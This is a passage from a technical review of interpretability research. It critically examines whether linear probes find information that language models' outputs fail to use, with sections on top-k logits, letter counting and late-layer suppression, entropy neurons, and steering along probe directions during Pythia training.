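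They also trained the probe only on questions where the model's most probable answer was right, and got a wrong answer to each by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. If they had instead taken right answers from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones, the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can answer, which wouldn't help to rank several answers to one question. They didn't test whether this choice made a difference.

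It does create a possible shortcut. The right answers in training were more probable than the wrong ones, so the probe could have learned to prefer probable text. But that preference would have lowered the probe's scores for the reference answers that the model never sampled, so it can't explain the probe's success on them.

The comparison is still uneven because the probe is trained on labels and the output scores are not. Rescaling a single output score can't change K, because the order stays the same, but a classifier trained on several output scores, or on the logits, might do better than any one score. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained such a classifier for recall questions and found no detectable advantage for the probe. The definition in *Inside-Out* requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and comparing it with three untrained scores only partly tests that.

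### Counting the top five tokens

A more generous measure of the output also counts right answers ranked below the top token. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k tokens with the highest logits. For Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the top token was right 17.2% of the time, and the right answer was among the top five tokens 57.9% of the time.

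Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that models store much more than they express. Their evidence doesn't involve a probe, however. The right answer is visible in the next-token distribution itself, below the top entry.

The 57.9% is probably too high. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "John" matches the name of any John. The same paper also reports k = 5 scores of 48.3% for well-known subjects, 42.4% for less known ones and 36.9% for obscure ones, and no average of these can reach 57.9%.

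A second experiment better indicates how many of these hits the model can turn into answers. The prompt told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know, and the model often gave that response. Tao and colleagues discarded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable token that remained and let the model continue from there. On well-known DBpedia subjects, this raised accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the larger Llama-3-70B. Allowing the models to say "unsure" had therefore suppressed some right answers, but the smaller model gained far less than one would expect from its top-five score.

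### What the final logits still contain

The full list of logits contains much more than its top entries. The logits are z = U·h, where h is the last normalised vector. In Gemma-3-27B they outnumber the entries of h by almost 50 to one, so there are far more equations than unknowns. As long as no column of U is a combination of the others, its pseudo-inverse recovers the vector exactly:

h = U⁺ z

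Anything a probe can read from the last normalised vector is also in the logits, although it may have almost no effect on the probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about an image with a logit of 8 for "yes" and 5 for "no". The token "blue" has a logit of −2 if the object in the image is blue and −4 if it isn't, so its probability is about 0.004% in the first case and 0.0006% in the second. The entropy of the distribution changes by about 0.0005 bits, but a probe that reads the logit of "blue" is always right about whether the object is blue.

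Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much survives in practice. They work at Apple and used three models that accept images. The models saw computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes and answered questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" in one word. Some images had added noise or blur, which tended to change the answer from "yes" to "no". Linear probes then tried to recover details of the image from the best internal layer or from a limited number of final logits. For Llama-3.2-11B, the results were:

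| What the probe reads | Error in noise level | Object's colour | Object's size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits | 0.77 | 14% | 55% | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" (about 10) | 0.21 | 29% | 63% | 1.65 |
| About 40 logits | 0.12 | 60% | 67% | 1.40 |
| About 80 logits | 0.07 | 75% | 72% | 1.18 |
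| About 600 logits | 0.03 | 78% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Best internal layer | 0.01 | 78% | 83% | 0.73 |

The "yes" and "no" logits mainly reflect the noise, which can change the answer, and contain very little information about colour or size. Even the noise can be read from them only weakly. The probe's error is 0.77 against a baseline of 1.00, so it explains only about a quarter of the variation, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the reading as highly accurate.

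Probes given 600 logits predicted the object's colour and size almost as well as probes given the internal vectors. The probes recovered details mentioned in the question more easily, but they could also recover details it didn't mention, such as the sphere's size when the question gave only its colour. These details had no practical effect on the probability of "yes" or "no".

The results also matter for privacy, because some commercial services let users see the 20 most probable tokens and their scores. Probes limited to that information still recovered many of the unmentioned details at better than chance. On two tasks, as few as 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat chance.

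This is another reason for caution about *Inside-Out*, whose output scores use only the probabilities of the answer's tokens or of a verdict on the answer. A decoder trained on a few hundred logits might recover some of the information the probe found, but results about coloured shapes don't show that it would for facts about marriages and record labels.

### Errors that confidence misses

Probes can warn when a model's answer is wrong. The model's own confidence can also do this, and which works better depends on the model. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the vector at the first token of an answer to predict whether the answer would be right. They also asked the model to rate its confidence after it answered. On trivia questions, the classifier was correct 78.2% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 72.7% for the model's rating. For Llama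 3 8B, the rating was better, at 78.9% compared with 75.9%.

Such comparisons don't show whether a probe adds anything to confidence, since it might mostly be reading confidence from the vector. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, addressed this with a probe that predicts whether a token's loss will be higher than the model's confidence suggests. The labels come from ordinary text, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. Carmichael then measured how strongly the probe's score correlates with the loss after controlling for different features of the output:

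| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest next-token probability and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus next-token entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The probe adds less when the controls include more of the output. Across 14 models, the controls in the second row removed an average of 60% of the correlation. Some of the correlation usually remains, even when Carmichael also controls for a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's vector. With that control, the correlation was 0.14 in both GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B.

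The amount that survives varies widely between model families. With the controls in the second row, it is 0.313 for Mistral 7B but 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.091, while the smallest Llama 3.2 model scores 0.286. In the Pythia family, where all the models had nearly the same training data and method, the three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10 and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38.

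The title's claim that architecture determines the result is too strong, since Mistral and Llama have the same overall shape but differ in training. The Pythia models are better evidence for the claim, but only one combination of layers and heads showed the low scores, so the results can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads.

For the practical test, Carmichael applied the probes, without retraining them, to three question-answering tasks, using instruction-following versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The probe and the confidence measure each flagged the worst-scoring 20% of answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but missed by the confidence measure. The share was lower for Phi-3 Mini on reading comprehension (6.6%) and on medical questions (4.1%).

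Flagging answers at random could produce figures similar to these. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, a second monitor that flags 20% of answers at random will catch 20% of the remaining 65%, which is 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated a random rate of 13.0% for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe caught 14.9%. The question-answering tasks have no such baseline, so their results don't show that the probe did better than chance. Even a good monitor scores low on this measure if it catches the same errors as confidence, and an exact copy of the confidence score would get 0%.

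None of the nine combinations included a Llama model, so we can't tell from them whether the weak signal in the larger Llama models matters for catching wrong answers. On ordinary text, where Carmichael counted any token with above-median loss as an error, the weak signal made only a modest difference. The probe alone caught 12.0% of errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 14.5% in Mistral 7B, although the correlation was more than three times as high in Mistral. On fluent, confident, false answers to TruthfulQA, the probes performed close to chance in all three models tested.

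## Counting letters and the late layers that lower the right answer

A language model receives tokens instead of letters. To count the i's in "distribution", it must know how its tokens are spelled and then add up the i's. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that small open models do both, but that their last layers then override the result. This is a stronger claim than the routing failure proposed for the recall experiments, because it implies that the right count reaches the late layers and they lower its score.

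Datta and colleagues gave the models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with counts of 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters were right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B and the Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts, whatever the word. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same patterns, and the versions trained to follow instructions were still right only around 40% of the time.

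### What the probes recover

For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the letter's count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, average accuracy was above 80% at most layers in every model. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was below 80% at every layer.

The probes' 80% is hard to compare with the models' 33% because the tasks differed. The probes' data included words that don't contain the letter, and the number of possible counts varied from letter to letter, depending on how many counts had at least 1,000 words. A probe that could only tell whether a letter occurs, and otherwise guessed the count, would score 50% if the possible counts were 0 to 3, 67% if they were 0 to 2, and 100% if they were 0 and 1. On the models' prompts, where every word contains the letter, the same probe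 would score 33%.

Datta and colleagues ran no control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed. They argue that they didn't need one because no word appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. But different words share tokens, so a probe can learn from the training words that "tion" contains one i and apply this to a new word with the same ending. If the vector at the end of a word records the word's tokens, a linear probe could add up their letters itself, even if the model never counted them. A classifier that receives only the list of tokens would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

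The probes for single tokens are better evidence, since no token appeared in both training and test data. They were more than 90% accurate in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, so the model's vectors seem to contain information about spelling.

The lower accuracy at the end of the prompt suggests that some of this information is lost before it gets there. This is at least as consistent with a routing failure as with suppression, because attention has to carry the count from the word to the final position before any late layer can override it there. Datta and colleagues looked for attention heads that specialise in carrying the count, but found only small effects scattered over many layers.

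### Two measures of the right answer's position

To find where the right answer loses out, Datta and colleagues use two measures:

logit difference = logit of the right count − average logit of the two leading wrong answers

probability gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the right count

The two can disagree. Suppose that the right count is 2, that the model answers "1", and that a late layer multiplies every logit by 5/3:

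| | Logits of 1, 2 and 3 | Logit difference | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 3, 1.8, 0.6 | 0 | 72%, 22%, 7% | 50 points |
| After the layer | 5, 3, 1 | 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 75 points |

The layer widens the probability gap by 25 points just by making the distribution sharper, without adding evidence for or against any count.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probability gap through the layers on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. They attribute the following losses to the last components, in percentage points:

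| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the final layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP of the final layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They describe these figures as probability taken from the right answer, but the gap also grows when a wrong answer gains probability and the right one doesn't change. They report that the final layer raised the probability of the model's favoured answer by about 7 points in Llama and 30 in Qwen. If all these figures are changes on the same prompts, the right answer lost less than one point in Llama's final layer, where the gap grew by 7.7 points, and gained about 13 points in Qwen's, where the gap grew by 17. This is only a rough check because the numbers are rounded averages with a large spread, but it suggests that these layers mostly promote a wrong answer and do little to lower the right one.

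### Looking only at wrong answers

Restricting the analysis to wrong answers makes late layers look harmful even if they have no information about the count. Consider an invented model in which the three counts are equally probable before the final layer. The final layer picks one of them at random, raises its probability to 50% and lowers the other two to 25%:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Right count before the final layer | Right count after it |
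|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 1/3 | 33% | 50% |
| Answered wrongly | 2/3 | 33% | 25% |
| All | 1 | 33% | 33% |

When the model answers wrongly, the final layer seems to suppress the right count, and the probability gap rises from zero to 25 points. Over all prompts, the final layer does not change the right count's average probability. Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers are spread nearly evenly, may be much like this model.

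The same problem arises in Qwen, which nearly always answers "1" and makes almost all its errors on words that contain the letter two or three times. A layer that always pushes towards "1" will lower the right answer on those words and raise it on words that contain the letter once. A fixed preference for "1" could therefore explain the pattern even if the layer doesn't respond to the right count.

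Prompts the model answers correctly can't provide a comparison, because the model's answer and the right count are the same token, so the gap between them is zero at every layer. A better test would measure how often, across all the prompts, the lens ranks the right count above the other two, a figure Datta and colleagues don't report. If this accuracy were well above 33% before the last layers and then fell to 33%, the last layers would be overriding a usable answer. If it stayed near 33% throughout, the lens would show no right answer for them to override.

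Their activation patching gives some separate evidence. They copied the outputs of single attention heads from one prompt into another with a different word or letter, and measured how far the logit difference moved back towards the first prompt's answer. Patching one head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the difference 10% to 15% in the wrong direction. They place this head in the final layer but label it layer 32, and the model has 36 layers, so the head may act earlier than they suggest. They also used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the first prompt, so the head may lower the right answer's score without changing which answer the model favours, which would not explain the errors.

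### Removing a late component

Datta and colleagues did not test whether removing a late component would restore the right answer. Such a test would need to cover all the prompts. Suppose that removing the final MLP changed Qwen's answer from "1" to "2" on every prompt. This would correct half of the errors, because half of the prompts Qwen had gotten wrong have a count of 2. But it would also make every previously correct answer wrong, so accuracy would stay at 33%.

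If accuracy over all prompts rose well above 33%, and removing other components did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the count had reached the final position in a form that the unembedding can read. A null result would be less informative, because the count might be missing from the final position, the model might not have converted it into output form, or the removal might have damaged the prediction in some other way.

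Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, ran this test on a related task, in which models count how often "apple" appears in a list that contains nothing else. With ten repetitions, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The logit lens pointed to one late MLP in each model as the last to write the wrong number. Venkatesh set the output of this MLP to zero in both models. In the larger one, Venkatesh also tried replacing it with its average output on lists of different words:

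| Right count | 1B model, intact | 1B model, MLP set to zero | 3B model, MLP set to zero | 3B model, MLP replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the MLP corrected none of the wrong counts and made the one right count wrong. Venkatesh's description of the MLP as overwriting a correct count therefore doesn't hold for this model's output. The lens reading just before the MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tested, so it was right only for the list of 12.

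The 3B model gives better evidence of overriding. With the average in place of the MLP's output, the model's answers were within one of the right count at every length tested, and three were exact. The rest of the network evidently had an approximate count that could determine the output. But each result comes from a single prompt. The average also came from lists of words, so it might have favoured plausible list lengths.

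This MLP's effect on the right answer depends on the format of the list. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the 3B model counted correctly and the same MLP favoured the right count over 14.

Venkatesh's evidence that the models had encoded the count is weaker than it looks. In the 1B model, the probe explained more than 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer on, but there were only 13 prompts, and in each one the count equaled the length of the list. A probe that read the length of the prompt would have done just as well. Lists that mixed "apple" with varying numbers of other words would separate the count from the length.

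*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested more directly whether models use what a probe can read. It first measured how many identical items 205 models could count before most of their answers were wrong. The median was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and the best model reached 627, so the limit isn't confined to small models. It then probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For counts within each model's limit, a linear readout at the final token gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in early layers, and 20 to 50 percentage points less often by the last layer.

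Setting the count along the readout's direction at the final token almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at the items' positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models. In those models, later computation can use the count at the items' positions, while the copy that a probe reads at the final token has little effect on the output. This is closer to a routing failure than to suppression by the last layers. Beyond each model's limit, no readout gave the exact count at any layer, so routing is not the only problem there.

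### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Late layers have general functions that could produce a pattern like Datta and colleagues' even without a special circuit for counting. Researchers described several of them in 2024. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but changes to the first layer were disastrous, and in Pythia so was swapping the last two. From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four overlapping stages:

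1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Layers up to about the middle build features. Probes improve quickly here, while the lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. Later layers turn the features into candidate next tokens.
4. The last layers adjust the resulting distribution, partly by removing features that the model no longer needs.

Part of the evidence for the last two stages comes from individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so U·w gives its direct effect on every token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons in the last few.

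Lowering the wrong candidates has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the right one, so suppression neurons don't necessarily lower the right answer. When Lad and colleagues trained probes on single neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing", the best probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found a related pattern in 12 newer models, including Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 2 models. They compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to strengthen what they detected, while in later layers they tended to remove it. This could help explain why probes often read a feature less well near the output. But they analyzed only the weights, so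 their results don't show which features the models remove on a given text, or whether any of them is a letter count.

A model's final layer can also reduce its preference for an answer it gets right. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found this in GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". The final layer's attention heads added frequent tokens, and its MLP moved the vector towards an average token. Lv and colleagues interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because a confident wrong prediction produces a very high training loss. Counteracting the effect raised the models' confidence in the correct answers.

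Final layers may lower leading answers in general, which would be a different explanation for the late-layer losses in letter counting. In that case, finding that these layers lower the right answer doesn't show that they caused an error. We would also need to know whether they lower it more than the alternatives, and whether the right answer was ahead before those layers.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

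Some neurons in the last layer change how spread out the next-token distribution is while barely affecting which token is most likely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these "entropy neurons" work. The neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding hardly responds to, which make up about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. They still affect the output because the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding is applied.

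Split the last vector into a part that the unembedding can read and a hidden part at right angles to it. Suppose that the readable part has a length of 3 and gives the logits 5, 3 and 1 for the answers "1", "2" and "3" when the hidden part is zero. An entropy neuron now adds a hidden part with a length of 4. The length of the whole vector becomes

√(3² + 4²) = 5

Normalisation now divides by 5 instead of 3, so every logit shrinks to three fifths of its value, giving 3, 1.8 and 0.6. This reverses the earlier example of a sharpening layer. The probability gap between "1" and "2" falls from 75 points to 50, and the entropy over the three answers rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits. However, "1" is still the most likely answer, and the readable part of the vector still points in the same direction.

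Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average activity, once with normalisation working as usual and once with the normalisation scale held constant. Holding the scale constant did not significantly change the effect on the loss for ordinary neurons, but for entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B.

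When a passage repeats earlier text, a model can predict the next token with great confidence. In GPT-2 Small, keeping one entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repetition reduced entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

Removing normalisation should therefore disable these neurons. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and trained the models further to adapt. Afterwards, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell by about 12%. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons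 explain only part of the overconfidence, since the other layers also have to work without normalisation.

Entropy neurons may look different in newer models. In GPT-2 they have unusually large weights, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B their weights are smaller than those of other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and concluded that they can't explain the difference in confidence between the two models. That search considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it could have missed entropy neurons like those in Llama-3-8B. Late layers also change confidence in other ways. According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi and colleagues found in 2025 that late layers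 improve the match between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In letter counting, rescaling the logits can change the probability gap but not the order of the answers, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Qwen's preference for "1" requires something that affects the three numbers differently. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output distribution towards or away from token frequencies in the training data. If "1" is more common there than "2" or "3", a shift towards those frequencies would favour it whatever word the model was given. Datta and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned a preference for low counts from ordinary text, where most letters in a word occur only once, but they didn't test which neurons produce this preference.

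## Steering along a probe's direction in Pythia during training

The letter-counting experiments tested models that had finished training, but a gap between what a probe reads and what a model outputs might narrow during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a change in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the weights at many stages of training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000.

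Each model answered four families of prompts. The first contrasts two answer formats, and the second adds distracting cues. In the third, the right answer goes against what the model learned to predict, and in the fourth, a related but wrong pattern interferes. The paper gives no example prompts, so it's hard to judge how much their wording reveals the answer.

### Three measures

For every combination of model, checkpoint and prompt family, Xun trained a logistic-regression probe at one site in the residual stream. Each probe's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. This is calculated like K in the factual-question experiments, except that the pairs come from different prompts rather than from candidate answers to one question. Chance is again 0.5 and perfect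 separation is 1.

The second measure applies the same score to the model's own output, using the answer margin:

s = logit of the designated answer − highest logit of any other token

This is a narrow view of the output. The experiments on coloured shapes showed that the full list of logits can contain a lot of information that the highest ones don't.

The third measure is a steering test. Xun scaled the probe's direction to length 1, added it to the residual stream at the probe's site and recorded e, the average change in s. Random directions of the same length, added at the same site, gave a standard of comparison:

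z = (e − average change for random directions) / (standard deviation for random directions)

Xun counted a result as indistinguishable from random when z was between −2 and 2.

### What changed during training

The probes scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards (0.982 on the final test items). The output took much longer to separate the answers. Xun gives its AUROC for four sizes:

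| Parameters | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| 12 billion | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

The table doesn't show a clear order by model size, although Xun concludes that the output catches up later in larger models. The smallest of the four models makes little progress during training, and at step 32,000 the 6.9-billion-parameter model is ahead of the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

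Steering was indistinguishable from random in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, it lowered the answer margin. It raised the margin in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

Before collecting these data, Xun registered the hypotheses that controllability starts at a point in training that shifts with model size, and that it develops steadily over time. The results were indeterminate for both. The estimated slope for size was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. Three of the six sizes showed a trend over time, and about a third of the combinations changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A replication on two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction. Xun had decided in advance to rate any replication with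 fewer than three sizes as "weak".

The results don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that representations become readable before they become causal. The probes were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint, and steering never became reliably effective at any size, so there aren't two starting points to compare. Xun also reports that reading came first in all 11 cases of one developmental pattern, but Xun defines the pattern partly by that order.

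### Would an untrained model score as well?

Nearly perfect probe accuracy at step 1,000 is suspicious when the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers are close to chance. The variable may be readable from the prompt itself. Suppose positive prompts contain the word A where negative ones contain B, and an untrained attention head averages the vectors of 20 tokens. The two averages differ by one twentieth of the difference between the vectors for A and B. This is small, but it's the same in every pair of prompts, so a linear probe can find it even though the model has learned nothing.

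*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends training the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, because comparing a probe with random guessing can't separate what a model computes from what was already in its input. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes scored almost as well on an untrained network for designing molecules as on the trained one, with scores within 0.036 of each other for every chemical property. The gap was larger in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), where features scored 0.60 to 0.68 in three untrained language models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones.

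Xun reports no such baseline, although Pythia makes it easy to obtain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints for each model, starting at step 0. Anyone using them would have to check the files, because Xun found that a public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model had identical weights under different checkpoint labels, and a community report found the same weights from step 0 to step 6,300. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's, or a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, would also help.

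A high score at step 1,000 could still reflect learning. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that Pythia models train on 2.1 million tokens per step, so each model has seen about 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000. Without the baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.990 comes from training on those tokens.

The reported probe results are also inconsistent with each other. Xun set a warning for probes whose development and test scores differed by more than 0.1, and reports that three probes triggered it. But if every score lies between 0.982 and 1, no difference can exceed 0.018.

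### How small an effect the steering test could detect

With 48 results and a threshold of 2, about two should fall outside the range by chance, but five did. If the results were independent and normally distributed, five or more would fall outside it by chance about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that steering ever had an effect. The isolated success at step 8,000 could easily be due to chance.

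The evidence for early harm is stronger. All 12 z-scores at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, including the eight that Xun counts as null. If the scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be negative once in 4,096 tries. They aren't fully independent, since each model contributes two, but steering along the direction probably did slight harm early in training.

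In the largest models, the steering test can't distinguish a direction with no effect from one with a small effect. Xun measured a noise floor for each model size, defined as the typical change in the margin from a random direction, and treated any effect below it as unresolved. The noise floor for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.0328 logits, while the largest effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study was 0.016. The test can still rule out a large effect at the strength tested, because a change of 0.016 logits alters the odds between two answers by less than 2%.

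Xun calls the typical size of the residual stream's component along the probe's direction "headroom", C. In the 12-billion-parameter model, C grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the component's typical size at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that the effect also stayed flat at the other strengths tested, which makes a push that was too weak a less likely explanation.

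Xun then divides the effect of a unit push by the headroom:

write-in = e / C

The write-in is 0.108% for the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of training, and Xun concludes that the output uses less and less of what the representation contains. But e is in logits and C is in units of activation, so their ratio isn't a true percentage. It also depends on the scale of the activations. If all the residual-stream vectors became ten times as long and the later layers compensated, every prediction would stay the same. C would be ten times larger, and a push of length 1 would have about a tenth as much effect. The write-in would therefore fall by a factor of about 100, even though the model used the variable exactly as before.

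The growth in C may itself be mostly a change of scale, because C measures the whole component along the direction, including any part that is the same for both answers. A better comparison would push the vector by the normal difference between the two classes. If effects are proportional to the push, the published figures imply that a push of size C would change the 12-billion model's margin by

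0.00108 × 2.16 × 2.16 ≈ 0.005 logits

That is still tiny. The flawed percentage doesn't undermine the finding that steering along this direction works poorly, but it also doesn't show that the model ignores the variable.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A direction can be excellent for reading a variable and poor for changing it, even when the model uses the variable. Let y be +1 or −1, let e be an unrelated disturbance that is +3 or −3, and let the vector be

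h = (y + e, e/10)

Suppose that the answer margin equals the first entry. The model uses y, since changing y from −1 to +1 raises the margin by 2. A probe can do better than the model by using the second entry to cancel the disturbance. With weights (1, −10), its reading is y + e − e = y:

| y | Disturbance | Vector | Probe's reading | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | (4, 0.3) | +1 | 4 |
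| +1 | −3 | (−2, −0.3) | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | +3 | (2, 0.3) | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −3 | (−4, −0.3) | −1 | −4 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 and the output's is 0.75, much as in a Pythia model in the middle of training. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is about (0.1, −1), and adding it to the vector raises the margin by only 0.1. The difference between the two class averages points along (1, 0), and adding a vector of the same length in that direction raises the margin by 1.

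Xun defends the probe's direction as the most direct way to push a representation along what the probe reads. It does change the probe's reading most directly, raising it by about 10 in this example, five times the difference between the classes. But most of that push goes into the second entry, which the model doesn't use for its answer.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) describes the same effect and calls the weight vector a filter, because its direction depends largely on the noise it must remove. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) contrasts this filter with the "pattern", the direction in which the activations change with the concept. The two directions are the same if the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is unlikely in a language model.

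Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Let Δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance within the classes, which describes how the vectors vary when the label stays the same. They computed a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

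where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a filter that avoids noisy directions, and a very large λ gives the difference of averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally.

The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, the best reading direction changed the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's earlier result on false Spanish statements. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, so a direction that reads well can also steer well.

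Even 21% is well above zero, and these were fully trained models. The mismatch could explain a weak effect in Pythia, but perhaps not one this close to zero. Xun didn't test the difference of averages, the obvious next step. As with erasing a single direction from BERT, finding no effect along one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the same variable along another.

### Other attempts to steer during training

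Xun writes that no earlier work had measured steering across training, but She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, had done so for the model CrystalCoder. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, then added a direction for anger, which they took from the main difference between paired contrasting prompts. Adding this direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. This matches the order Xun proposes, though steering did eventually work in CrystalCoder. But She and colleagues multiplied their directions by the same factor at every checkpoint, so the strength of the steering relative to the activations may have changed as the activations grew or shrank.

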